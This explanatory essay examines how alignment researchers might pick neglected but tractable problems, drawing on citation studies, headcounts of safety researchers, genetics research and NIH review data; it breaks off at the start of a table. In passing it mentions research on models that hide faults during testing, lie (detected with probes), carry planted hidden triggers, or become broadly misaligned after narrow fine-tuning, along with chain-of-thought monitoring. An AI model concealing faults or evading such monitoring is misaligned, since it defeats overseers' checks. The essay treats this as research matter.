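# Choosing neglected but tractable alignment problems: the evidence from scientometrics

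## Choosing an alignment problem and what citation records can show

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, without harmful aims or behaviour of their own. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for all efforts to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and government standards. It uses "alignment" for the technical problem of getting very capable systems to behave acceptably even in the worst cases, when someone is trying to make them fail or when conditions change.

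Alignment research includes several lines of work. Some researchers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which is roughly how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works. Some study interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. Others build evaluations, or "evals", which test what a model can and will do. Fewer work on theory, such as designs whose safety could be proved mathematically. Specialists disagree about how far along the field is. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, still fears there isn't enough time to learn by trial and error.

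Researchers with limited time and funders with limited money are usually advised to choose an alignment problem that is neglected, meaning that it gets little effort compared with others, and tractable, meaning that extra effort would produce a good deal of progress. People often add that such problems tend to lie where two disciplines meet. Researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science through its publications, citations, authors and grants, have tested the beliefs behind this advice on millions of papers, but almost none of those papers are about alignment.

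### AE Studio's "neglected approaches"

The fullest version of the advice, as it applies to alignment, comes from AE Studio, which 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, describes as a software company whose client work pays for its alignment research. When the company began in 2016, it planned to put its consulting profits into brain-computer interfaces, devices that let a brain and a computer exchange signals, hoping that people with enhanced abilities would then solve problems such as alignment. By December 2023 it had concluded that advanced AI was coming too soon for that. Cameron Berg and colleagues at AE Studio set out a new agenda in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people often discuss alignment. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a catalogue of alignment agendas, puts the effort at about 15 full-time equivalents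 (FTEs).

The reasoning in the post starts from how young the field is. AE Studio holds that the range of plausible directions is vast and that researchers have properly explored only a small part of it. The popular agendas may therefore sit on local maxima, places where every small change makes things worse although something much better lies further off. The remedy is to take "many shots on goal", and a footnote gives the arithmetic. Let each unexplored approach $i$ have a small probability $p_i$ of being crucial, and treat these probabilities as independent. The chance that at least one approach is crucial is then

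$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i).$$

With 100 approaches at 1% each, that is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches it is over 99%.

The arithmetic is correct, and AE Studio calls the model highly simplified, but the result depends mostly on the inputs. The 1% chance for each approach is an assumption. At 0.1%, the same 100 approaches give a little under 10%. The model also assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. If there is an even chance that all of them fail for some shared reason, and each otherwise has a 2% chance, each still has a 1% chance overall, but the 63% drops to about 43%. Reaching 63% also requires somebody to pursue all 100 approaches and recognise the right one. A small group that can manage five of them has a chance of about 5%. Whether that beats adding the same people to a crowded agenda depends on how much is left to find there, which the formula doesn't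 include.

The post lists ten ideas that, in AE Studio's judgement, have a reasonable chance of helping, have not been explored enough and suit the company's skills. The first is to reverse-engineer prosociality by using findings from neuroscience about traits such as empathy and self-control to build AI systems on similar principles. Another is to have leading neuroscientists work with interpretability researchers. Others include using brain signals to train models, developing architectures with provable safety properties, and lobbying government to fund alignment research. The company presents all ten as first guesses, some probably wrong, and invited outsiders to submit their own ideas for small prizes. It also planned to search for neglected areas by analysing a very large collection of alignment texts, which would itself be a small scientometric study.

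AE Studio offers what it calls best guesses about why such ideas are neglected. For prosociality, it suggests that people may confuse learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI will resemble a brain, and that a community rooted in mathematics and computer science may not see much current cognitive science. In its current statement of purpose, AE Studio puts more emphasis on money and careers, arguing that talent and funding concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas". It now also favours methods that make a model both more capable and better aligned, because it expects developers to keep these methods through later rounds of improvement and remove the others. Shallow Review describes this as a search for "negative alignment taxes", where an alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for safety.

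AE Studio's main evidence that the field needs more directions is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 55% agreed to some extent that the field should be more multidisciplinary, and several asked in written answers for cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. AE Studio later summarised one result by saying that fewer than one in ten respondents believed today's methods would solve the core problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

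These numbers are only a rough guide. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, so the sample consists of readers of that site who chose to respond, and the answers date from spring 2024. The researchers also had a declared interest in neglected approaches, though they released the anonymised data so that others could check. A bigger problem is that they infer more than their questions support. Respondents were keenest on evaluations and interpretability, and Berg and colleagues suspect this is because those areas offer progress that is "measurable, and prestigious" in the short term. They may well be right, but they asked which directions looked promising, and a respondent who favours interpretability because it works would have given the same answer.

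### The argument in five premises

Put AE Studio's case together with the common advice to work where fields meet, and the whole argument needs five premises.

1. Some valuable directions in alignment get too little work.
2. They get too little work because of incentives, such as funding, jobs and prestige, and not because they are poor directions.
3. Unusual combinations of ideas yield more breakthroughs than familiar ones.
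4. People or teams who cross fields can capture that gain.
5. What earns citations in science at large is a fair guide to what makes progress in alignment.

AE Studio states the first outright and relies heavily on the second. Something like the third underlies its remark that groundbreaking innovations often turn up in unexpected places, and something like the fourth underlies its plan to recruit from traditionally overlooked disciplines such as neuroscience. The fifth does not come from AE Studio, but anyone who cites studies of science in general to support intersection work (alignment research that takes concepts, methods or people from another discipline) has to assume it, usually without mentioning it.

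The first two premises are enough to justify working on a neglected direction, but that direction could lie entirely inside machine learning. The case for looking between disciplines also depends on the third and fourth. If the third were true and the fourth false, unusual combinations would still be valuable, but a computer scientist who spent three years retraining in neuroscience might see none of the benefit.

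The second premise would do the most damage if it were false, because neglect would then be a warning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes an experience familiar to most researchers: finding out, months or years into a project, that somebody elsewhere had tried the same thing and quietly dropped it. A direction with six papers may be one that few people thought of, or one that forty people tried and most dropped without publishing. The following sections examine the evidence on each premise, beginning with how researchers measure neglect.

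### What the records contain

Scientometrics relies on publication databases. OpenAlex, which is open, is a common choice, and others include Web of Science and PubMed. A typical entry gives a paper's title, authors and their institutions, journal or conference, year and references. Nearly everything else in scientometrics comes from combining these fields. A paper's references show which earlier work it drew on, and so how unusual its mixture of sources was. Searching the references of later papers shows how many of them cite it. Following an author's name over time shows their career and changes of topic, and names that appear on the same paper form a network of who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used such a network to map 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Some databases also include grants, patents or clinical trials.

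Citation counts are the standard measure of success, but they need adjusting. A few papers receive a very large share of all citations while most receive hardly any, so averages mislead. Fields also differ in how much they cite, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The usual fix is to compare a paper only with others from its own field and year, and to call it a hit paper if it is among the most cited. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) uses the usual cut-off of the top 5% and, as a check, also divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The cut-off is a convention, and *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) uses the top 1% and the top 10%, alongside a plain count of citations over five years.

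Under the usual cut-off, 5% of papers count as hits. So when a study reports that some kind of paper is "twice as likely" to be a hit, its chance is 10% rather than 5%, and nine in ten such papers are still not hits.

*Social Physics* (2026), a survey of quantitative research on society, lists the standing objections to citation measures: citations depend on field and time, customs about authorship differ, databases cover some literatures better than others, and impact is not the same as quality. Coverage is an especially awkward problem for alignment because AE Studio's agenda and its survey both came out as web posts, and a database of journal articles may contain neither. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) combined OpenAlex with scraped data to count papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, and found 438 from academic institutions and 255 from companies between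 January 2020 and March 2025. The choice of field also matters, since an alignment paper may have few citations compared with the rest of computer science but many compared with other alignment papers.

### Projects that leave no paper

Publication data have a worse defect, the survivorship problem, because they omit projects that failed before publication. No adjustment to citation counts can correct this. According to one assessment in *Reporting all results efficiently*, 50 to 80% of projects funded by the US Food and Drug Administration and National Institutes of Health lead to no publication. In one US programme of social-science experiments, fewer than a quarter of null results (those that gave no significant support to the hypothesis) were published, compared with nearly two-thirds of studies whose hypotheses mostly or wholly held up. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of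 Study Publication Bias* compares groups of medical studies and finds that between 21% and 93% of the studies in a group were eventually published, with positive results consistently published at a higher rate than negative ones.

A hypothetical example shows how this can affect a finding. Suppose 1,000 teams each start a project joining two fields, and another 1,000 each start a conventional project. Only some of the teams work in well-funded laboratories.

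| Projects | Started | Published | Hits | Hits per 100 published | Hits per 100 started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, rich labs | 600 | 300 | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| Intersection, other labs | 400 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Intersection, all** | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Conventional, rich labs | 125 | 100 | 12 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Conventional, other labs | 875 | 700 | 28 | 4 | 3.2 |
| **Conventional, all** | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 5 | 4 |

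Suppose a publication database contains 400 intersection papers and 800 conventional papers, with 40 hits in each group. The published intersection papers are twice as likely to be hits. But the database omits 600 intersection projects and 200 conventional projects that came to nothing. When those are included, both kinds of project produced 4 hits per 100.

In the example, intersection papers do better overall only because rich labs wrote most of them. Among published papers, the hit rate is 12% for both kinds of project in rich labs and 4% for both in other labs. A team that moves to an intersection lowers its own chances, from 9.6 to 6 hits per 100 attempts in a rich lab and from 3.2 to 1 elsewhere. So a doubled hit rate in the published papers can accompany a real loss for everyone who acts on it. One could as easily invent numbers in which poorer labs do most of the intersection work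 and the published papers understate a real advantage. You can't tell which case holds from the published columns alone.

That intersection projects die more often, as they do in the table, is a guess, but a recent exchange gives it some backing. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared research ideas from large language models (LLMs) with the ideas in high-quality papers by people. The models' ideas clustered around bridging one line of work to another, while the human papers were more varied. Dahl (2026) objected that a published paper is a survivor, and no random draw from the ideas people have. Ideas that connect two literatures are easy to think of, and weak ones are easy to reject, so people may have just as many of them and publish few. Dahl's diagram of this is schematic and estimates nothing. He proposes a proper test, which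 is to give human researchers the same background reading as the models and collect their first ideas, or else to sample rejected submissions and unfunded proposals. (He adds, cheerfully, that his own comment merely bridges statistics and the paper in question.)

If Dahl is right, the same filter distorts the evidence for two of the five premises. It makes intersection work look rarer than it is among the things people try, which makes premise 1 look better supported than it is. It also lets only the stronger attempts through, so the average attempt looks better than it was, which has the same effect on premise 3.

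Researchers, like projects, can drop out of the data. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows scientists who published at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, as deep learning took over the field. Of these scientists, 1,398 published there in 2012, 588 in 2015 and 841 in 2022. Those who left for good are missing from the later figures, so the study models who left and puts bounds on how much their absence could change its results. Few studies of science can do the same for projects that never became papers.

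Researchers need better comparisons to get closer to cause. They can compare papers by the same person, which largely removes differences in talent and temperament. They can look for an outside event that affected some scientists but not others for reasons unrelated to their work. They can also use the occasional cases in which a funder or university assigns something at random. Comparing published papers across different authors, with adjustments for whatever the database includes, is much easier and gives much larger samples, but it leaves the problem in the table largely unsolved.

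### Whether citations track progress in alignment

Even if a study got all of this right and showed that some way of working causes more hit papers, Premise 5 would still have to hold before the result could guide a decision about alignment, and Navaie gives a reason to doubt it. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure and even if it is hiding its faults during the test. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark, but alignment researchers need to know what happened in the other 0.1%. Research careers reward novelty and quick publication, which patient checking of somebody else's safety claim does not offer.

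Navaie has little evidence so far that such checking is scarce. In a pilot, he coded ten alignment papers by himself. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as about 28%. The pilot also did not measure how many citations checking would earn. But if his account of the incentives is right, citation counts will predictably credit the paper that introduces a method and undervalue the one that shows where it fails.

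Citations are some evidence of whether a technique is useful. Researchers who adopt a technique generally cite the paper it came from, and in a young field a technique that nobody adopts is probably not helping much. It is harder to say how closely adoption corresponds to safer systems, because the field has no agreed measure of progress to compare citations with. Respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey named the lack of objective measures of research impact as one of their significant worries.

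## Neglectedness: measuring how little work a direction gets

Neglected problems, which get little effort compared with others, are attractive because returns usually diminish. The first people to work on a problem tend to make the easy gains, leaving less for each person who joins later. If every researcher added the same amount regardless of how many others were working on the problem, crowding would not matter.

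### What one more person adds

The usual way to put numbers on this is to assume that progress grows with the logarithm of effort, so that going from 10 people to 20 buys as much progress as going from 100 to 200. Let $n$ be the number of people working on a problem, $I$ its importance (the value of a unit of progress) and $T$ its tractability (how much progress a given proportional increase in effort buys). The value of the work is then $IT\ln n$, and one more person adds

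$$IT\ln\frac{n+1}{n}\approx\frac{IT}{n}.$$

So importance, tractability and neglectedness multiply together, with $1/n$ as the neglectedness. 80,000 Hours and many funders compare problems in roughly this way.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 15 FTEs at AE Studio and 100 to 200 trying to reverse-engineer the computations inside models. If we take the larger group to be 150 and assume the two areas are equally important and tractable, one more person adds $\ln(16/15)=0.065$ to the small area and $\ln(151/150)=0.007$ to the large one, so the newcomer does nearly ten times as much good in the small area.

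A tenfold difference in either of the other factors cancels this advantage. If reverse engineering is ten times as important, or ten times as tractable, the extra person adds about 0.066 there, slightly more than in the small area. A neglected problem that is a third as important and a third as tractable as a crowded one also loses almost all of its advantage. People can usually estimate a headcount to within a factor of a few, but two sensible researchers can easily disagree tenfold about how important or tractable an alignment agenda is.

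Michael Dickens, who surveyed AI safety for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the same reasoning to argue for work on how advanced AI will treat animals. He supposes a 20% chance that AI aligned with human wishes still turns out badly for animals, and says the topic gets much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety gets. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the money already invested, as he says it may, the animal work is more cost-effective. Dickens calls this an extremely basic case, and it only works if a dollar goes about as far on both problems.

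The factor of ten also depends on the assumption that progress grows with the logarithm of effort. If progress grew with the square root of effort, a person joining the small area would add only about three times as much as one joining the large area. Some problems may need a minimum number of people before anyone makes much progress, because researchers need colleagues to share tools with and to check their results. Nobody can fit the true curve for alignment without an agreed measure of progress.

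Using today's headcount for $n$ also leaves out past and future work. The first people to work on a problem get the easy gains, so the relevant number is closer to all the work ever done on it. An area with three people now may have had thirty for a decade. If an area has 15 people today and will have 150 in three years, someone else would soon have done much of what a newcomer does now. The newcomer mostly speeds things up, which may still be worth a lot if time is short.

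### Why an area is empty

Two areas with five people each can have very different prospects, depending on why there are only five.

Sometimes a direction is neglected because people haven't thought of the question. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. Others could probably have run the experiment earlier, since fine-tuning was already routine. By the end of the year Arb Research counted 17 outputs on the subject and estimated that 10 to 50 FTEs were working on it. AE Studio hopes to find this sort of neglect.

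Other areas are small because people left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on agent foundations, the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is and what aligning one would mean. It stopped its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy. Few people still work on agent foundations, and a newcomer could mistake this for a sign that the area was overlooked. People may leave because a problem looks hopeless, but they also leave because of money, or because they expect advanced AI too soon for slow work to produce results. A newcomer should find out why people left, and the easiest way is to ask them.

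Other work has had to wait until there was something to study. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for bad intentions, made little sense until models wrote out reasoning that they relied on. Arb Research now estimates that 10 to 100 FTEs work on it. A smaller agenda, "High-Actuation Spaces" (1 to 10 FTEs), prepares for future AI that runs on a different kind of computation from today's. Its followers argue that present interpretability methods wouldn't carry over to such systems. They may be right, but they can't test much until somebody builds one.

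A headcount doesn't distinguish these cases. Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but in 2025 it held two entries, compared with about 70 agendas in the whole catalogue. It seems more likely that most abandoned work goes unannounced than that alignment researchers almost never abandon an agenda.

### Counting people

A headcount from September 2025 lists about 70 organisations doing technical AI safety work, with an estimated 600 FTEs, and estimates another 500 FTEs in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same person's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. They found organisations by searching the web with the help of an AI research tool, then guessed each one's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

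The total is probably too low. Readers pointed out that the list leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the list puts at 10 FTEs, thought 18 was closer. Another reader noticed that each revision of the count raises the figures for earlier years, because organisations that were there all along keep turning up. If the same thing is happening now, that reader reckoned, the current figure could be 50 to 100% too low, which would make the true one 900 to 1,200. (There are mistakes in the other direction too. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.)

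Company work is the largest uncertainty. The headcount includes 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI, while Arb Research lists an alignment team, a preparedness team and a safety-systems group made up of several teams there. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means routinely training models to behave as their developers want. Whether they count depends on how the field is defined, but including them would roughly double its size. Companies publish only part of what they do, so a direction that looks empty from outside may have a dozen people working on it at one company.

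Estimates of growth agree more closely. The headcount's fitted curve gives 21% a year for technical FTEs, and Arb Research also says around 20%. The curve probably understates growth because its model assumes that every organisation has always had its present size, so it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company began. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year.

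At 21% annual growth, the 600 people working in 2025 would become about 730 by late 2026. The number could rise much faster. By one forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, and if only a tenth of them stayed in technical work, that would add at least 200. A researcher who picks a direction because it had five people in 2025 should check how many it has now before starting.

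### Counting agendas and papers

To choose a direction, you need numbers for each one, and these are much rougher. Arb Research gives estimates for most of its agendas. The largest, besides reverse engineering, are tests of models' capabilities, deliberate attacks on models, and filters that block harmful use, each with 100 FTEs or more. The smallest are Steven Byrnes's programme on brain-like AI (1 to 5), work on human inductive biases (4) and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda (3), which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both people and AI. By the formula, one more person adds about 43 times as much to Kosoy's agenda as to reverse engineering. Either many people are making a serious mistake, or most of them believe that reverse engineering is much more important or tractable.

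A range of 1 to 10 FTEs can hide large differences in neglectedness. The previous year's edition, *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024), listed Alex Altair's group in that range, and he wrote in to say that the average for the year was 2. A newcomer adds $\ln 2=0.69$ to the log of the headcount if one person is already there, but 0.095, about a seventh as much, if there are ten. For the smallest agendas, which matter most to people looking for neglected work, it is better to write to the researchers than to use the table.

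The categories are at least as much of a problem as the counts. According to the catalogue's *Methodology* page, the same people and papers may appear under several agendas. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability name the same ten people, and both give 30 to 60 FTEs. The catalogue's 14 interpretability agendas add up to between 380 and 930 FTEs. The September 2025 headcount puts each organisation in a single category and counts 122 people at interpretability organisations. That figure includes everyone it counts at Anthropic, whatever they work on, and leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which it files under miscellaneous. These two careful estimates of how crowded interpretability is, made within months of each other, therefore differ by a factor of three to eight.

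Comparing one year with the next doesn't help much, because Arb Research reorganised its categories between 2024 and 2025. The number of links also rose from about 300 to about 800, partly because the field grew and partly because the reviewers "looked harder". They took about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. The entry on AE Studio originally had correct links but invented titles, apparently from a language model, for all three papers and a critique. The reviewers have since corrected the list of papers.

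Other researchers have mapped the literature by its text. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected research papers and posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and used software to group the papers by similarity. They found five clusters: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The map is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates ChatGPT and most of today's agendas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a lot of practical work on problems such as robustness and interpretability in existing systems.

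The two maps differ mainly because their makers looked in different places. Agent foundations is well known to readers of the Alignment Forum but barely appears in journals. Much work on robustness to unusual inputs appears in journals but rarely on the forum, so a forum reader could easily think that nobody does it. A direction can therefore look neglected in one place while a fair number of people work on it in the other.

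### Ratings from 2022 and where people went

In one case, we can compare an old judgement about neglect with what happened next. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, rated safety problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They called the ratings a rough sketch of the situation at the time and weren't trying to predict which problems people would work on. The table sets some of their neglectedness ratings beside the nearest agendas in Arb Research's 2025 catalogue. The matching is approximate, and the totals count some people twice.

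| Problem in 2022 | Neglectedness (3 = most neglected) | Nearest agendas in 2025 | Estimated FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | Interpretability, apart from the two honesty agendas below | 350–840 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1 | Filters against misuse; attacks on models | 200 or more |
| Trojans (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) | 2 | Defence against poisoned training data | 5–20 |
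| Honest AI | 3 | Lie detectors; extracting what a model knows | 30–90 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | Models' values; AI and the social contract | 35–40 |
| Power aversion | 3 | Two agendas on corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2–20 |

The problems that Hendrycks and Mazeika considered crowded in 2022 are still more crowded than the others, and the gap has widened. They gave both honesty and power aversion three dots for neglectedness, but honesty now has a recognisable research community, while power aversion still has hardly any researchers. Neglectedness alone would have given a researcher no reason to choose one over the other.

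Hendrycks and Mazeika gave interpretability, which they call transparency, three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability. A reader who followed these ratings would have chosen another direction, but hundreds of people went into interpretability anyway. Much of their work uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many simpler features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. *Sparse Coding*, the catalogue's entry on this work, estimates 50 to 100 FTEs and lists 44 outputs in a single year. It also links to several critiques. Researchers had found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and that they appear to find meaning even in models with random weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. For this part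 of interpretability at least, the low tractability rating looks about right, though others still find sparse autoencoders useful for steering models.

The ratings look less sound given what happened in honesty research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described honesty as the problem of getting models to assert only what they believe, and suggested checking models for inconsistency and training them not to repeat falsehoods. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested looking at a model's internal representations to find out what it holds to be true. Much of the 2025 work took that route, training probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect when a model is lying. Probes come from interpretability, and Arb Research files both honesty agendas there. So researchers in interpretability, the crowded area, built some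 of the tools that made progress possible in honesty, the neglected one. The formula treats each area as separate, so it gives interpretability no credit for this.

The 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed that researchers deliberately plant hidden functions in models to test whether detectors could find them. By 2025 this was an ordinary method, and the models were called "model organisms". The paper was useful here because it proposed an experiment people could run, which is different from telling them that an area has too few researchers.

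### Whether neglect is a sign of low value

All this assumes that neglected directions aren't simply poor ones, which is the second premise of the case for them. A critic could object that if a problem were any good, more researchers would be working on it. The best evidence on this comes from human genetics, where researchers have a full list of genes they could study and some independent evidence about which ones matter.

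Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a small minority of them account for most of the papers. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger and colleagues (2018) trained a statistical model on the chemical, physical and biological properties of each gene to learn why some get more attention than others. A small set of these properties, together with what biologists knew about related genes in laboratory animals, predicted fairly accurately how many papers a gene had. The same information also helped predict when the first paper on a gene appeared and how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on it. Many of the predictive properties had made a gene or its protein easy to study with the methods of earlier decades.

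So biologists still mostly study the genes that were easy to study when the field was young, even though methods have improved. Career incentives help explain why. Stoeger and colleagues found that doctoral students and postdocs who concentrated on little-studied genes were about half as likely to later run their own laboratories.

Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays and reporting of results*, looked for the stage at which little-studied genes drop out of research. Modern experiments can test nearly all genes at once, and they regularly link little-studied genes to diseases. But when scientists write up the results, they tend to put well-known genes in the title and abstract. Later papers that cite the experiment also leave out the little-studied ones. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 possible explanations for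 which genes scientists highlight and found a statistically significant association for 33 of them, so no single factor explains the choice.

This is good evidence that neglect in a mature science can have little to do with value, because researchers passed over genes that the experiments had already given them a reason to study. Richardson and colleagues also found that papers on little-studied genes may receive more citations than others, though the survivorship problem makes this weaker evidence.

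Neglect is harder to measure in alignment than in genetics, because nobody can list every possible direction the way the genome lists genes, and no experiment scores them all at once. A partial measure would be to run an automated audit on a model, record every strange behaviour it finds, and check a year later which ones other researchers had followed up. If they had mostly followed up the behaviours that already had a name and a literature, alignment would have the same problem as genetics. The genetics also gives sceptics some support, because the neglected genes really were harder to study when people first passed over them. A neglected direction in alignment may still be that hard to study.

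### What happens in very large fields

Crowding may also change how a field treats new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join that list. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received about 1.5% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 5.7% when it published 100,000.

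Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and that competition among new ideas keeps most of them from getting sustained attention. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Fields get older as they grow, and an older field may have a settled canon because its early papers really were the important ones.

Alignment is far smaller than the fields where these effects are strong. But many alignment researchers publish in machine learning, one of the largest fields in science, and their reviewers and readers have that whole literature to keep up with. A paper on a topic that only four other people work on still has to compete with that literature for attention. Choosing such a topic may even make things worse, since fewer people would notice a good paper on it and cite it.

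## Tractability: whether anyone can tell in advance what will yield

Tractability, the factor $T$ in the formula for neglectedness, is harder to estimate than a headcount because it depends on the results of work nobody has done yet. So people often judge it by things they can already see, such as how easy a problem looks, how quickly it gives feedback or how many papers come out of it.

Tractability is different from ease, quick feedback or publishability. Sequencing the human genome was difficult and took more than a decade, but biologists knew how to do it, so more money reliably bought more sequence. An easy problem can be less tractable if somebody has already solved it, because further effort adds nothing. Feedback can also come quickly without much progress. An attacker can often show within hours that a new defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training)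 doesn't work, and the next defence may fail just as fast. A small gain on a benchmark may be enough for a paper, while ruling out a popular approach may teach the field more but be harder to publish.

### Whether alignment research favours easy problems

Some alignment theorists complain that most of the field works on easy problems and neglects those that could block success. They explain this first by selection. Suppose one newcomer works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can check is misleading. Another works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. After a few months, the first understands why ELK is hard but doesn't know how to make progress, and moves to policy work or runs out of money. The second has a small working demonstration, so funders renew the grant. If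 this happens with hundreds of newcomers, most of those who remain will be working on problems that gave early results, whether or not those problems matter.

The theorists also claim that people who glimpse the hard part of a problem turn away from it and find a reason afterwards. This is difficult to test, because any reason a researcher gives can count as an excuse. The selection argument is stronger, since it doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or dishonest. It also implies that a growing number of papers on a direction is weak evidence that the direction will help with alignment, even if it is good evidence that researchers can publish on it.

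Researchers who prefer experiments reply that the theorists don't agree on what the hard problems are, so most of their lists must be at least partly wrong, and a person who sticks to a wrong one can waste years too. Some early theory assumed an AI with unlimited computing power, or one with a clean boundary between itself and the world, and real systems have neither. The experimenters also point out that many academics dismissed simply making language models bigger as shallow and unoriginal, and it worked.

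The theorists can answer that experiments on today's models mostly teach people about today's failures. If a far more capable system could hide its faults, a method that depends on finding and fixing faults would stop working just when it mattered. That may be right, but then both sides are claiming foresight, since the theorists claim to know which problems will block success and the experimenters expect manageable problems to lead them to the important ones. The experimenters' route did work in the honesty research described earlier, which borrowed its probes from interpretability, though such cases are easy to find in hindsight.

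### Reviewers' scores at the NIH

The largest body of evidence on whether experts can foresee results comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score each grant application, and the NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better. A 2015 analysis of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, controlling for each applicant's past papers, past grants and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. So the reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

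Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in output. If one grant is drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

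The two results are consistent. In the reanalysis, each extra point on the score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point gap corresponds to 96 fewer, which is a lot when the median grant received about 128. But the reported figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 600 citations, far more than 96. A funder who makes thousands of grants therefore gains something by following the scores, while a researcher choosing one project learns almost nothing from them.

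Some of this noise comes from differences between fields and grant years, which Fang and colleagues did not adjust for, rather than from the reviewers. Both analyses also leave out rejected applications, so they can't show how well reviewers recognise bad ones. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. They suggest that reviewers only identify the top 20% and that the NIH then choose among these at random or according to its priorities.

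### What specialists expected in 2025

NIH reviewers judge detailed proposals in established fields. Alignment specialists have a harder task when judging whole areas of a young field, as O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked them to do in *Expert Survey*. They listed 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, which covers most technical alignment work as well as subjects such as data-centre security. They invited 515 researchers, starting with the first authors of papers they had used as examples of each area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

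Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76, some of which appear below.

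| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
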